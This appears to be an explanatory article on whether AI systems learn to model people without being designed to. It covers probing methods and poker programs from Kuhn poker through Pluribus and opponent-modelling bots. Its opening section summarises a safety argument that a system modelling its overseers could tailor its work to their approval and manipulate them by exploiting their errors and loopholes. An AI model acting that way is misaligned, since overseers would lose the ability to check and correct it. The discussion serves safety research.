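# Do AI systems learn to model people without being designed to? Evidence from poker, Diplomacy, driving and recommendation

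## What counts as a model of a person, and how to look for one

In artificial intelligence (AI), a human model is information inside a system that lets it predict what people will do, want or believe. Engineers build some human models on purpose, while others form during training without anyone asking for them, because information about people helps with the task. It is disputed whether a capable system will come to model people regardless of what its makers want. Poker programs, programs that play the negotiation game Diplomacy, driving software and recommender systems (which choose what appears in a person's online feed) are useful cases for this question because they all work among people, but their makers gave them very different amounts of human behaviour to learn from.

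This question bears on a proposal in AI safety by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), they urged researchers to put more effort into advanced AI that works without human models. One of their two main reasons was that human models can make a system's work harder to check. Suppose a very capable system designs a transit network for a new city, and its makers test it on invented city data and like the results. If the system has much information about transit and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, it may have fitted its designs to that approval, so the makers' judgment is no longer an independent check. Avoiding human models would not remove the problem entirely, because engineers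 who reject bad-looking designs and debug the system also select, more weakly, for designs that fool them.

Their other main reason is that mistakes in building the system would have worse outcomes. A bug that reverses the sign of an objective does more harm if the objective is about human preferences than if it is about abstract puzzles. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers also has most of what it needs to manipulate them, because it can work out which errors they tend to make and which loopholes they will overlook.

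Kumar and Garrabrant did not think these arguments were decisive, and they admitted that human models may be hard to keep out. People use transit networks, so even stating a task about one conveys something about people. Puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Still, they conjectured that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by an algorithm is significantly less likely to develop human models than an AI trained on text and video that people made. Driving policies that learn in simulation without human recordings come close to testing this conjecture. Researchers disagree about whether a broadly competent system could avoid modelling people at all.

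### How systems learn to act among people

The conjecture is about what a system learns from, which depends on how it is trained. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system turns what it observes into actions. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a number called the reward, such as the number of chips it wins at poker. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The reward can be defined without reference to other people, even when earning it depends on them.

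Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses classification to predict which action a person would take in a given situation. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used behavioural cloning to model human players of a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. They used 12 to 17 recorded games for each of five kitchens. A cloned policy is a human model by design, because its output is a prediction of what a person would do.

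In self-play, a system improves by practising with and against copies of itself, so it needs no recordings. The game theory concept of equilibrium explains how such a system can go on to beat people it has never met. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time wins, draws and loses equally often whatever the other player does, and so averages zero. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property is an equilibrium, and each strategy in it is an equilibrium strategy.

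The equal mix neither needs nor uses information about the opponent. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, it still averages zero, whereas a player who always answers with paper averages a quarter of a point per round (one half minus one quarter). A model of the opponent therefore helps here, but acting on it is risky, because an opponent who notices the habit can switch to scissors and win every round.

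Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff, which the opponent's mistakes can raise but not lower. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree in which a program that plans for the worst case expects 3 points but gets 7 because its opponent blunders. There is no such guarantee when the players share a payoff. In their second tree, the program aims for 8 points because it assumes its partner will play perfectly, but the partner errs and both get 1. In mixed-motive games, such as Diplomacy and most traffic, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

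Cooperative and mixed-motive games often have several workable solutions, just as drivers can all keep right or all keep left. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem of this kind. Self-play gives agents no particular reason to settle on the convention that people use. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes that agents trained together often arrive at arbitrary conventions that work only among themselves. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a reworked version of the cooking game, self-play agents signalled by placing an ingredient on the middle counter.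 With an unfamiliar partner, they stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong recipe.

When two conventions earn the same reward, a system that practices only against copies of itself cannot learn which one people follow. It has to get that information from people or from traces they have left in the environment.

### Four things called a human model

Writers use "human model" to mean at least four things, and a claim that is true of one may not be true of another.

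Information about people can be present in a task or an environment before any system has learned anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a room with an intact vase in the middle. Someone has been walking around the room without breaking the vase, so that person probably cares about vases. The paper's algorithm searches for the description θ of what the person wants that maximizes p(s₀ | θ), the probability that a person with those wants would have produced the room's present state s₀. It calculates this by adding up the probabilities of all the paths by which such a person could have produced s₀. In one test, a robot had no assigned task and saw only some apple trees and a basket with two apples in it. The algorithm inferred that apples belong in baskets, and the robot harvested more.

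The method failed when the vase stood far from any path the person would have taken. The vase's survival then carried no information about what the person wanted, and the robot broke it. The researchers also had to supply the rules by which the environment changes and the assumption that people act more or less in line with their wants. Information left in an environment becomes a model of a person only when something in a system extracts it, and here the researchers built the extractor themselves.

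The simplest candidate for a model of a person inside the system is a prediction of behaviour. The cloned Overcooked players, for example, output a probability for each of six actions, with no explanation of why a cook would turn left.

A system can predict what a person will do without using that prediction to choose its own actions. Driving software could in principle forecast that a pedestrian will step off the kerb and still brake by a rule that ignores the forecast. The worry about manipulation seems to depend on the system using its predictions, since a prediction that doesn't affect its choices can't help it exploit anyone.

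In the most demanding sense, a model of a person represents their beliefs and goals, which could help predict what they will do when their habits are no guide. There is some evidence of this in language models. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that probes can find where a model distinguishes its own knowledge from that of others. It also reports that altering a model's internal representations of belief changes its performance on theory-of-mind tasks, which test reasoning about what other people think.

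### Designed, implicit and needed

A designed model is a model of people that engineers deliberately put into a system, as a component, a training target or a body of human data to imitate. An implicit model arises in training without any component or training target meant to produce it. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for implicit models, using software partners in place of people. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent with a memory to play Overcooked, rewarding it only for the cooking. Its partners varied in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. Over an episode, the agent's memory accumulated information about how fast its current partner was at each job.

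For each system, we can ask whether its makers designed in a model of people, whether one arose anyway, and whether the system needed one to perform as well as it did. The answers vary independently. Carroll and colleagues built in a model trained to imitate people, but it predicted them badly in two of the five kitchens, and the agent trained with it did less well there. A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability never loses on average, and does so without modelling anyone.

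Published descriptions of a system's components, training target and data usually show whether it was designed to model people. Some cases are borderline because human knowledge enters indirectly, for example through a hand-written reward or a scenario copied from real life. It is harder to establish whether a system learned such a model without being designed to, because that requires looking inside the network.

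### Reading facts out of a network

A neural network computes in layers, and the numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations, leaving the network itself unchanged, to test whether some fact can be read from them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. To find out whether the network's first hidden layer carries the language of the input, researchers train a probe on that layer's activations, with each input labelled English or French. If the probe can identify the language, the activations contain that information. The probe learns a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k, multiplies it with the activations g to get a score wₖ · g, and gives the answer with the highest score.

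A probe's accuracy means little by itself. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can be interpreted only by comparison with a baseline. One baseline is a probe trained on the activations of a randomised network, which shows how much can be read from arbitrary features. Another is a probe trained on shuffled labels, which shows how much the probe can memorise. For systems that act among people, the most useful baseline is often a probe that receives the raw input. If a network has no memory, its activations cannot contain anything about the present scene that the input lacks, so the gap between the two probes measures how much easier the network has made it to read the fact being probed for.

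Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, ran this comparison on a small scale. An agent in a grid world pressed a button to collect apples. If it took too many, a simulated human grew angry and began to take them away. The agent could prevent this with an electric fence, but the fence reduced its reward, so it helped to switch it on just before the human grew angry. Wichers then trained small classifiers, on 50 labelled examples each, to tell whether the simulated human was content. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier that read the agent's activations scored 0.93, and one that read the raw image scored 0.80. For a second agent, which lost nothing when the human took apples, the classifier that read activations scored only 0.79. This control is the most informative result, because the activations' advantage disappeared when the human's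 mood did not affect the reward. However, the human was a figure in a toy world, and the scores do not establish that the agent acted on the information.

A network can encode information that its task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect from the network's activations, well above chance, whether a string contained a c. They found the same effect in English when they trained one network only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help it, and an otherwise identical network on mixed tenses. Probes for tense scored 82.2 per cent on the first and 82.4 per cent on the second, where chance is 50 per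 cent. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word representations that both networks started with. Without them, the scores fell to about 61 per cent and were again almost equal.

This affects how to read the Overcooked result. Mon-Williams and colleagues found the clearest record of partner speed in the agent that had trained with many partners and could direct them. But an agent trained with only one partner also carried some of this information, and more of it than an agent that had trained with many partners but could not direct them. Telling partners apart could not have helped the single-partner agent in training, so part of what the probes found may be an incidental trace. Their baseline, a probe trained on random numbers, is also weak. It rules out luck, but it does not show how much a probe could have read from a raw record of the partner's movements.

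Specialists now agree that information can be available in a network without being used. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this well established, and a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because the network may hold the fact in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. The researcher also has to choose the property in advance, as Belinkov points out, so a probe for "aggressive driver" could miss a network that sorts drivers in some other way.

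### Changing what the network holds

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe has found by intervening, which means changing that information and observing the effect. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this clearly, although it involves no people. Its agent had no built-in planner and played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, a probe with 160 parameters used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would later step onto that square, and from which direction. It did far better than a probe on the raw board.

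The researchers then intervened on the network by adding the probe's weights to the activations at a chosen square, g′ = g + wₖ. The weights wₖ for an answer k point in the direction that represents k inside the network. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the detour to the square where the detour began. When they did this in the third layer, the agent solved 98.8 per cent of the levels by the long route. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 27.8 per cent, though the rate varied widely between random directions. In a version where a box had to take the detour, the rates were 80.6 per cent with the probe's directions and 4.1 per cent with random ones.

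The random comparison matters because any disturbance may push an agent off its usual path. With that comparison, the result is good evidence that the agent acted on the information. In an experiment Belinkov describes, though, erasing grammatical properties from a language model's activations did not always hurt its performance much, even when a probe had detected those properties accurately. Even a successful intervention shows only that this network relies on the information, and another might do the task equally well without it.

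### Behaviour, and training without people

Behavioural tests change the person, or a stand-in, and check whether the system responds suitably, without examining the inside of the network. Mon-Williams and colleagues swapped the agent's partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths. Soup deliveries picked up again after the swap, and the agent moved the new partner to the job at which it was faster. This shows that the agent adapts, which is much of what one wants to know, but not how it does so. A few simple rules about recent delays might produce the same behaviour as a stored estimate of the partner's speed. Tests with real people are harder to interpret because people adapt too. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, some players worked out the self-play agent's fixed route to the serving counter and kept out of its way, so a good joint score may be due more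 to the person's model of the agent than to the agent itself.

Testing whether a system needed information about people requires comparing it with a similar system that never had any. Carroll and colleagues trained one set of agents to play a cooking game through self-play, with copies of themselves, and another with a model that imitated human players. They then paired both sets with 60 people recruited online. The agents trained with the imitator scored higher in three of the game's five kitchens and about as high as the best self-play method in the other two. The imitator's erratic play may have helped merely by exposing the agents to more situations. The researchers think this is unlikely, because agents trained with a varied population of partners failed in much the same way as the self-play agents, but they do not rule it out.

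A comparison of this kind measures what human data adds to performance in a given task. It doesn't show whether an agent trained alongside a cloned human predicts what people will do or only has habits that suit them. The amount of human data can also matter, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares driving policies trained with none and with as little as 30 minutes. A system trained without human data may still learn something about people, because even a simulated road has lanes and junctions that people laid out for their own use.

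## Poker programs that beat professionals without modelling them

The poker programs that beat professional players between 2016 and 2019 trained on no records of human play, and with one small exception they did not adjust to the people they faced. Yet poker seems to demand a model of the other player, because a bet can mean a strong hand or a bluff. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) quote John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, who said such games involve asking yourself "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". A three-card version of poker shows how a program can play well without modelling its opponent.

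### Poker with three cards

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised Kuhn poker as a model small enough to solve completely. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks (declines to bet) or bets one more chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. A player who faces a bet must either call (match it) or fold (give up the pot). When nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips if someone called a bet and one chip otherwise.

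The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. With a king, the second player always bets or calls. With a queen, they check when they can and call a bet one time in three. With a jack, they fold to any bet, but after a check they bluff one time in three. The first player has one equilibrium strategy for each number α between 0 and 1/3. The first player bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α, and never bets a queen. If the first player checks and the second player bets, the first player folds a jack, calls with a king, and calls with a queen with probability α + 1/3.

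These bluffing rates follow from the payoffs, not from psychology. Suppose the first player has checked a queen and now faces a bet. The second player is equally likely to have the jack or the king, and bets every king but only a third of the jacks, so one bet in four is a bluff. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips the rest of the time, for an average loss of one chip, the same as folding. The first player could profit by always calling if the second bluffed more often, or by always folding if the second bluffed less often.

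When α = 0, the first player never bets. If both players use their equilibrium strategies, the six equally likely deals turn out as follows.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, so the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Every other α gives the same figure, which is the value of the game to the first player. Two equilibrium players who take turns going first break even.

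The same strategy profits from some mistakes without any information about who makes them. If the second player bets every queen after a check, the first player still folds jacks and calls with kings, and so wins an extra chip whenever they hold the king against a queen, which raises their average result from −1/18 to +1/9 of a chip per hand. The strategy gains nothing from some other mistakes, such as never bluffing, although a first player who knew that the second player never bluffed could profit by folding every queen to a bet.

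### Why the guarantee holds against anyone

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. The game is zero-sum, so the second player wins −u(x, y). Let x\* and y\* form an equilibrium, and let v = u(x\*, y\*), the value of the game. By the definition of equilibrium, the second player cannot gain by switching from y\* to any other strategy y, so −u(x\*, y) ≤ −u(x\*, y\*). Reversing the signs gives u(x\*, y) ≥ v. By playing x\*, the first player therefore averages at least v against any opponent, whether a beginner or a champion who has studied x\*. The same argument guarantees the second player at least −v.

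It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. Suppose x′ and y′ form another equilibrium, with value v′. Then v ≤ u(x\*, y′) by the guarantee, and u(x\*, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) = v′ because the first player cannot gain by leaving x′. So v ≤ v′, and swapping the two equilibria gives v′ ≤ v. All equilibria therefore have the same value, and a strategy from one works against a strategy from another. A program can thus find an equilibrium strategy by itself, without learning a convention from people.

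### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Kuhn poker has 12 decision points, each defined by the player's own cards and the betting so far, while the poker people play for money has trillions or more. The standard way to find an equilibrium strategy for such games is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which needs only the rules. The program plays both sides, and at each decision point it starts by choosing among the available actions at random.

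After each round, the program calculates the regret for each action, which is how much better or worse that action would have done than the mixture of actions the program used. In the earlier example, the first player has checked a queen and faces a bet. While both sides play at random, the bettor is equally likely to have a jack or a king. Calling averages 0, folding gives −1, and an even mixture gives −1/2, so the regret is +1/2 for calling and −1/2 for folding. The program can calculate this because it controls the opponent too. It weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to that point, leaving out the player's own earlier choices. The regret is called "counterfactual" because it is calculated as if the player had been trying to reach that point.

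The program then adds each regret to a running total R(a) for the action a. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals:

probability of a = R⁺(a) / Σ_b R⁺(b)

Here R⁺ equals R when R is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all actions b available at that point. If no total is positive, the program goes back to choosing at random. In the example, only calling has a positive total, so in the second round the program always calls with a queen. As calls become common, bluffing with a jack starts to lose chips, so the regret total for checking with a jack grows and bluffs become rarer. Calling then wins fewer chips, and the two sides keep adjusting to each other.

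The strategies of single rounds may keep circling like this, so the last step is to average them over all rounds. Total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose neither side could have won more than ε extra per round by playing the best single strategy throughout. Then, if both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching to another. This bound approaches zero as the program keeps playing.

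### Three programs for two players

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in stages, with four rounds of betting. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of two forced opening bets. Professionals regard 50 mbb as a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand in a two-player game loses 750 mbb.

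Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe Cepheus, a program for the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of their 2015 announcement. They used CFR+, a variant of the algorithm that resets negative totals to zero so that an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it proves useful. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores. A perfect counter-strategy could win only 0.986 mbb per hand from the resulting program beyond the value of the game. Someone who played that counter-strategy without error for 12 hours a day over 70 years would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

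Cepheus played no formal match against professionals. Visitors to its website lost 170 mbb per hand over 3.6 million hands, but many left before finishing a match. Among those who played at least 500 hands, the best fifth lost 87 mbb per hand. The calculated bound is much stronger evidence than these games, since it applies to every opponent.

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to the chips they have, and the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Because the game is so large, DeepStack calculates a strategy only when it has to act, and only for the rest of the current hand. It looks a few actions ahead, and a neural network estimates what each possible hand would be worth from there. Moravčík and colleagues trained the two main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations that they had solved by computer. In late 2016, 33 professionals played 44,852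 hands against DeepStack, which won by 492 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. After a statistical correction for luck, the estimate was 486 mbb, more than 20 standard deviations above zero. Only 11 of the players completed the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin, but its 70 mbb lead over the eleventh could have been due to chance.

Those players did not specialise in the two-player game. Libratus faced four who did in a 20-day match in January 2017, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Before the match, the program used CFR to solve a simplified version of the game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only certain bet sizes. During play, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand. Over 120,000 hands, it won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each of the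 four individually. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of such a result by luck is about 0.0002. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final lead as $1,766,250 in chips.

### Six players, and no guarantee

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer carries a performance guarantee (Ganzfried 2022, *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*). The proof fails because what one player loses by a mistake may go to a third player, and two players who both change strategy can together hurt someone who keeps to an equilibrium. The choice of equilibrium also starts to matter. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with a game in which several lemonade sellers each pick a spot on a ring, trying to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and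 sellers who each choose one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced.

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player program, computed its basic strategy through self-play in eight days on one 64-core server, which would cost about $144 at cloud prices. It refined that strategy by searching ahead during play. In one experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals, drawn each day from a group of 13. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with a standard error of 25 (p = 0.028). In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, and the copies won by an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.014). Their lead over one of the two professionals was not statistically significant on its own.

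The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. The tests were one-tailed, the samples were smaller, and no theorem extends the results to players who weren't tested. Still, Pluribus came out ahead in both formats, though it used no human data and never adjusted to its opponents. Poker's ban on teaming up may have helped, because it leaves players little to agree on. In seven-player Diplomacy, where alliances are central, agents trained only by self-play do badly among people.

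### What might still count as a model of the opponent

Poker programs calculate with ranges, which list the hands a player might have at some point and the probability of each. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hand is proportional to the chance of being dealt it multiplied by the chance that someone holding it would act as the player did. Calculating the second chance requires a strategy for the opponent, and the programs use one from their own self-play. In Kuhn poker, for example, the one-in-four chance that a bet is a bluff is correct if the bettor plays the equilibrium strategy. If the bettor is a person who never bluffs, the figure is wrong, but the guarantee still holds.

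A range describes a copy of the program, so it predicts people only to the extent that they play like the program. Professionals do in some ways. During self-play, Pluribus gradually stopped "limping" (merely matching the big blind at the start of a hand), which professionals also consider a mistake in nearly every seat. But Pluribus often opens a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call, a play that is traditionally considered a mistake and that professionals make much less often. A model of a rational player is thus a rough model of a good human player, even though it was built without any information about humans.

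Assuming that the opponent plays the same strategy as the program can also backfire. Earlier programs recalculated the end of a hand as if the opponent had been following the program's own precomputed strategy, and an opponent could beat them by playing differently. Brown and Sandholm tested this on small versions of poker. In one, the assumption raised the amount a perfect opponent could win from 41 to 397 mbb, while a safe method, which protects against every possible hand, lowered it to 10. In another, the assumption did better, at 6 mbb compared with 23 for the safe method. Libratus relied on the assumption once in a hand, when it first reached the third betting round, and used the safe method after that.

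Between decisions, DeepStack stores a limit on what each possible opponent hand can earn, rather than a range, which is an estimate of how likely the opponent is to hold each hand. It then searches for a strategy that keeps every hand within its limit. The stored limits don't change when the opponent acts. Other programs need a rule for interpreting a move that no equilibrium player would make, because Bayes' rule gives no answer in that case. Ganzfried proposes assuming that the opponent is otherwise as rational as the observed move allows. That is a belief about the opponent, but it comes from theory and uses no data about real players.

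Unlike the other programs, Libratus learned something from the people it faced. During the match, it recorded which opening-round bet sizes the four professionals used most as a group. Each night it selected about three sizes that were common and far from any it had already solved, calculated equilibrium responses to them, and added the finished ones to its strategy by morning. One version of this calculation assumed that the opponent would always use the new bet size. Brown and Sandholm admit that this was riskier and could count as exploiting the opponent, so Libratus used the result only against players who bet that amount most of the time.

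Their paper says that Libratus's techniques use no human data, which is hard to reconcile with this component. By design, the bet sizes gave the program a small amount of information about people. They guided where it should calculate, but its responses came from self-play and, in the main version, were meant to work against anyone. No version without the repairs played in the match, so their contribution is unknown. DeepStack and Pluribus won without a similar component.

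When Pluribus searches ahead, it allows each player to switch, for the rest of the hand, to one of four strategies: the precomputed one, or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. Brown and Sandholm included these so that the search would not settle on a one-sided strategy that an opponent could exploit. The four strategies look a little like types of human player, but Pluribus does not estimate which one a particular person resembles.

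### Stratego, Generals.io and language models

Newer programs have extended the result to games with far more hidden information. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which allows over 10³³ arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in hold'em. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program trained from scratch by self-play. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt. At the 2025 world championship, attendees won 2 of 40 games against it.

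Ataraxos does contain an explicit model of its opponent, a network that predicts the identity of hidden pieces. But the researchers trained this network on the program's games against itself, so it predicts where a copy of Ataraxos would have put its pieces. The program still won by a wide margin, even though the network doesn't capture habits peculiar to human players.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar success in an online war game where fog hides most of the map. The agent learned by playing against its current self, with rewards only for winning or losing, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent by Straka and Schmid, which began by imitating expert players, had only reached the top 25. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the comparison is loose.

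The Generals.io agent also receives a record of how the opponent's total army and territory have changed over the last 512 steps. Straka and colleagues included it so that the agent could infer whether an unseen opponent is expanding or gathering forces. The agent may therefore form some estimate of what its current opponent is doing, which would be more like the partner-speed estimates in Overcooked than anything in Cepheus. It learned to use these records entirely by playing against itself.

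Language models make a rough contrast, since their training data includes a lot of human writing about poker. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested a range of them against their company's self-play program, which does not model or adjust to particular opponents. The best of them, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, then gave newer models a detailed guide written by experienced players, and GPT-5.5's loss against the same program fell from 132 to 57 mbb per hand. Human knowledge clearly helped, though the guide's writers had also studied equilibrium solutions. The losses also don't show that knowing about people is useless in poker, because the language models sometimes misread their own cards.

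### What the result depends on

Two-player poker shows that a program can beat the best human players without a model of people. The guarantee behind this holds only when the two sides have exactly opposed interests and the training method gets close to an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the first programs to defeat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and suggest this was because the training methods did not ensure convergence to an equilibrium. The Generals.io agent's training method does not ensure it either, although the agent stayed at the top of the public rankings for two months.

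Poker is also unusually easy to simulate. A few rules determine everything that can happen, and the score is a count of chips. The simulated players need not be realistic, because the strategy has to hold up against every legal way of playing. By contrast, a driving simulation needs realistic people, because whether a manoeuvre is safe depends on how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

Finally, the guarantee only sets a minimum for a program's average winnings. Bowling and colleagues matched Cepheus against Hyperborean 2009, an older program with serious flaws. Cepheus won 19 mbb per hand, while a perfect counter-strategy would have won 441.

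## Poker programs that learn their opponents' habits

An equilibrium strategy protects a poker program against every opponent, but it wins less than it could against one who plays badly. Researchers began building programs to exploit bad play long before anyone could compute an equilibrium for full-size poker. Such a program needs information about its specific opponent, and it can lose heavily if that information is wrong.

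### What an equilibrium player gives up

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker plays the equilibrium strategy except for one bad habit. With a queen, they always fold to a bet instead of calling one time in three.

A first player who uses the equilibrium strategy with α = 0 never bets, so the habit has no effect and the first player still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. The other equilibrium strategies do no better. Against a queen, the habit raises the average result of betting a jack from 0 to 1 chip and lowers that of betting a king from 4/3 to 1, because the opponent always folds. The first player bets kings three times as often as jacks, so the two effects cancel.

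A first player who has noticed the habit can do better by bluffing with every jack and checking every king. An opponent with a queen would fold if the first player bet the king, but an opponent with a jack sometimes bluffs after a check. The first player plays queens as before. The table gives the average result of each deal in chips, and the last column shows the results if the opponent instead always calls with a queen.

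| First player's card | Second player's card | Equilibrium strategy (α = 0) | Exploiting strategy, queen always folds | Exploiting strategy, queen always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 | +2/3 | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 | +4/3 | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average of the six deals | | −1/18 | +1/9 | −7/18 |

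If the opponent calls with a queen at rate c, the exploiting strategy earns 1/9 − c/2 chips per hand, which beats the equilibrium strategy only when c is below 1/3. Compared with equilibrium play, it earns 1/6 of a chip more per hand if the program is right that the opponent never calls with a queen, and 1/3 of a chip less if the opponent always does.

The first player also has to discover the habit, and can only see how the opponent responds to a bet by making one. Even then, if the opponent folds, the first player doesn't see the card and so cannot tell directly whether it was a queen.

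### Loki and Poki

In the 1990s, a group at the University of Alberta set out to build a program that could beat the best human players at Texas hold'em. Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998) described the resulting program, Loki, in *Opponent Modeling in Poker*. They wrote that a world-class program would need strong opponent modelling. Libratus and Pluribus later showed this to be wrong, but it was a reasonable view at the time, because two leading researchers on equilibrium computation had just written that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve full-scale poker.

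For each opponent, Loki kept a weight for every pair of cards the player might hold. The weight was an estimate of how likely the player was to have acted as they had with those cards. Unlike the ranges in equilibrium programs, these weights came from records of how often that player folded, called and raised.

Suppose Loki estimates from those records that a player bets with hands of strength 0.6, give or take 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the player bets, Loki multiplies the weight of each possible hand of strength s by (s − 0.4)/0.4, with the multiplier limited to between 0.01 and 1. A queen and ten of spades is a good starting hand, but its strength is only 0.22 once a three, a four and a jack are on the table. Its weight drops from 0.90 to about 0.01, so Loki practically rules it out.

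One copy of Loki with these individual models played 100,000 hands against nine copies of a simpler version. It won about $5,000 in a game with $2 and $4 bets, while the others lost more than $550 each on average. However, all of its opponents were also versions of Loki. Loki also won consistently against people in free online games, but so did the older version, and Billings and colleagues had too few hands to tell whether the modelling helped.

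Better evidence came from Loki's successor, Poki. In *Improved Opponent Modeling in Poker*, Davidson, Billings and colleagues trained small neural networks on the recorded hands of seven online players to predict what each would do next. The networks were right about 81 per cent of the time on new hands, compared with 57 per cent for the old statistical model. For one player, a network predicted actions with 85.6 per cent accuracy, but always guessing "call" would have been right 61.8 per cent of the time.

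The researchers used the networks only to find out which facts best predicted a player's next action. They then added two of these facts, the player's previous action and the previous amount to call, to the opponent model Poki used during play. In the beginners' room, Poki roughly broke even with no opponent model, won 0.09 small bets per hand with the old one, and 0.22 with the improved one. In the advanced room, the improvement made no clear difference (0.09 before and 0.08 after), although Poki had a long losing streak there that may have been bad luck.

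Davidson and colleagues suggest that results also differed between the rooms because the improved model inferred more from each action, which made Poki easier to fool. Strong regular players could play a very good hand passively until late in the deal, and Poki would rate their hand as weak. In many runs its win rate fell noticeably after about 5,000 hands, apparently because the regulars had adapted. Poki's designed model thus predicted real people and earned more from some of them, but the people were modelling Poki too. *The Challenge of Poker* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2002) called Poki's play reasonably strong but still short of world class.

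### Learning from hands nobody shows

Poki's statistics had no principled way to handle folded hands, where the opponent's cards stay hidden. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes' Bluff*, treat the opponent's whole strategy as the unknown. The program starts with a prior, a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

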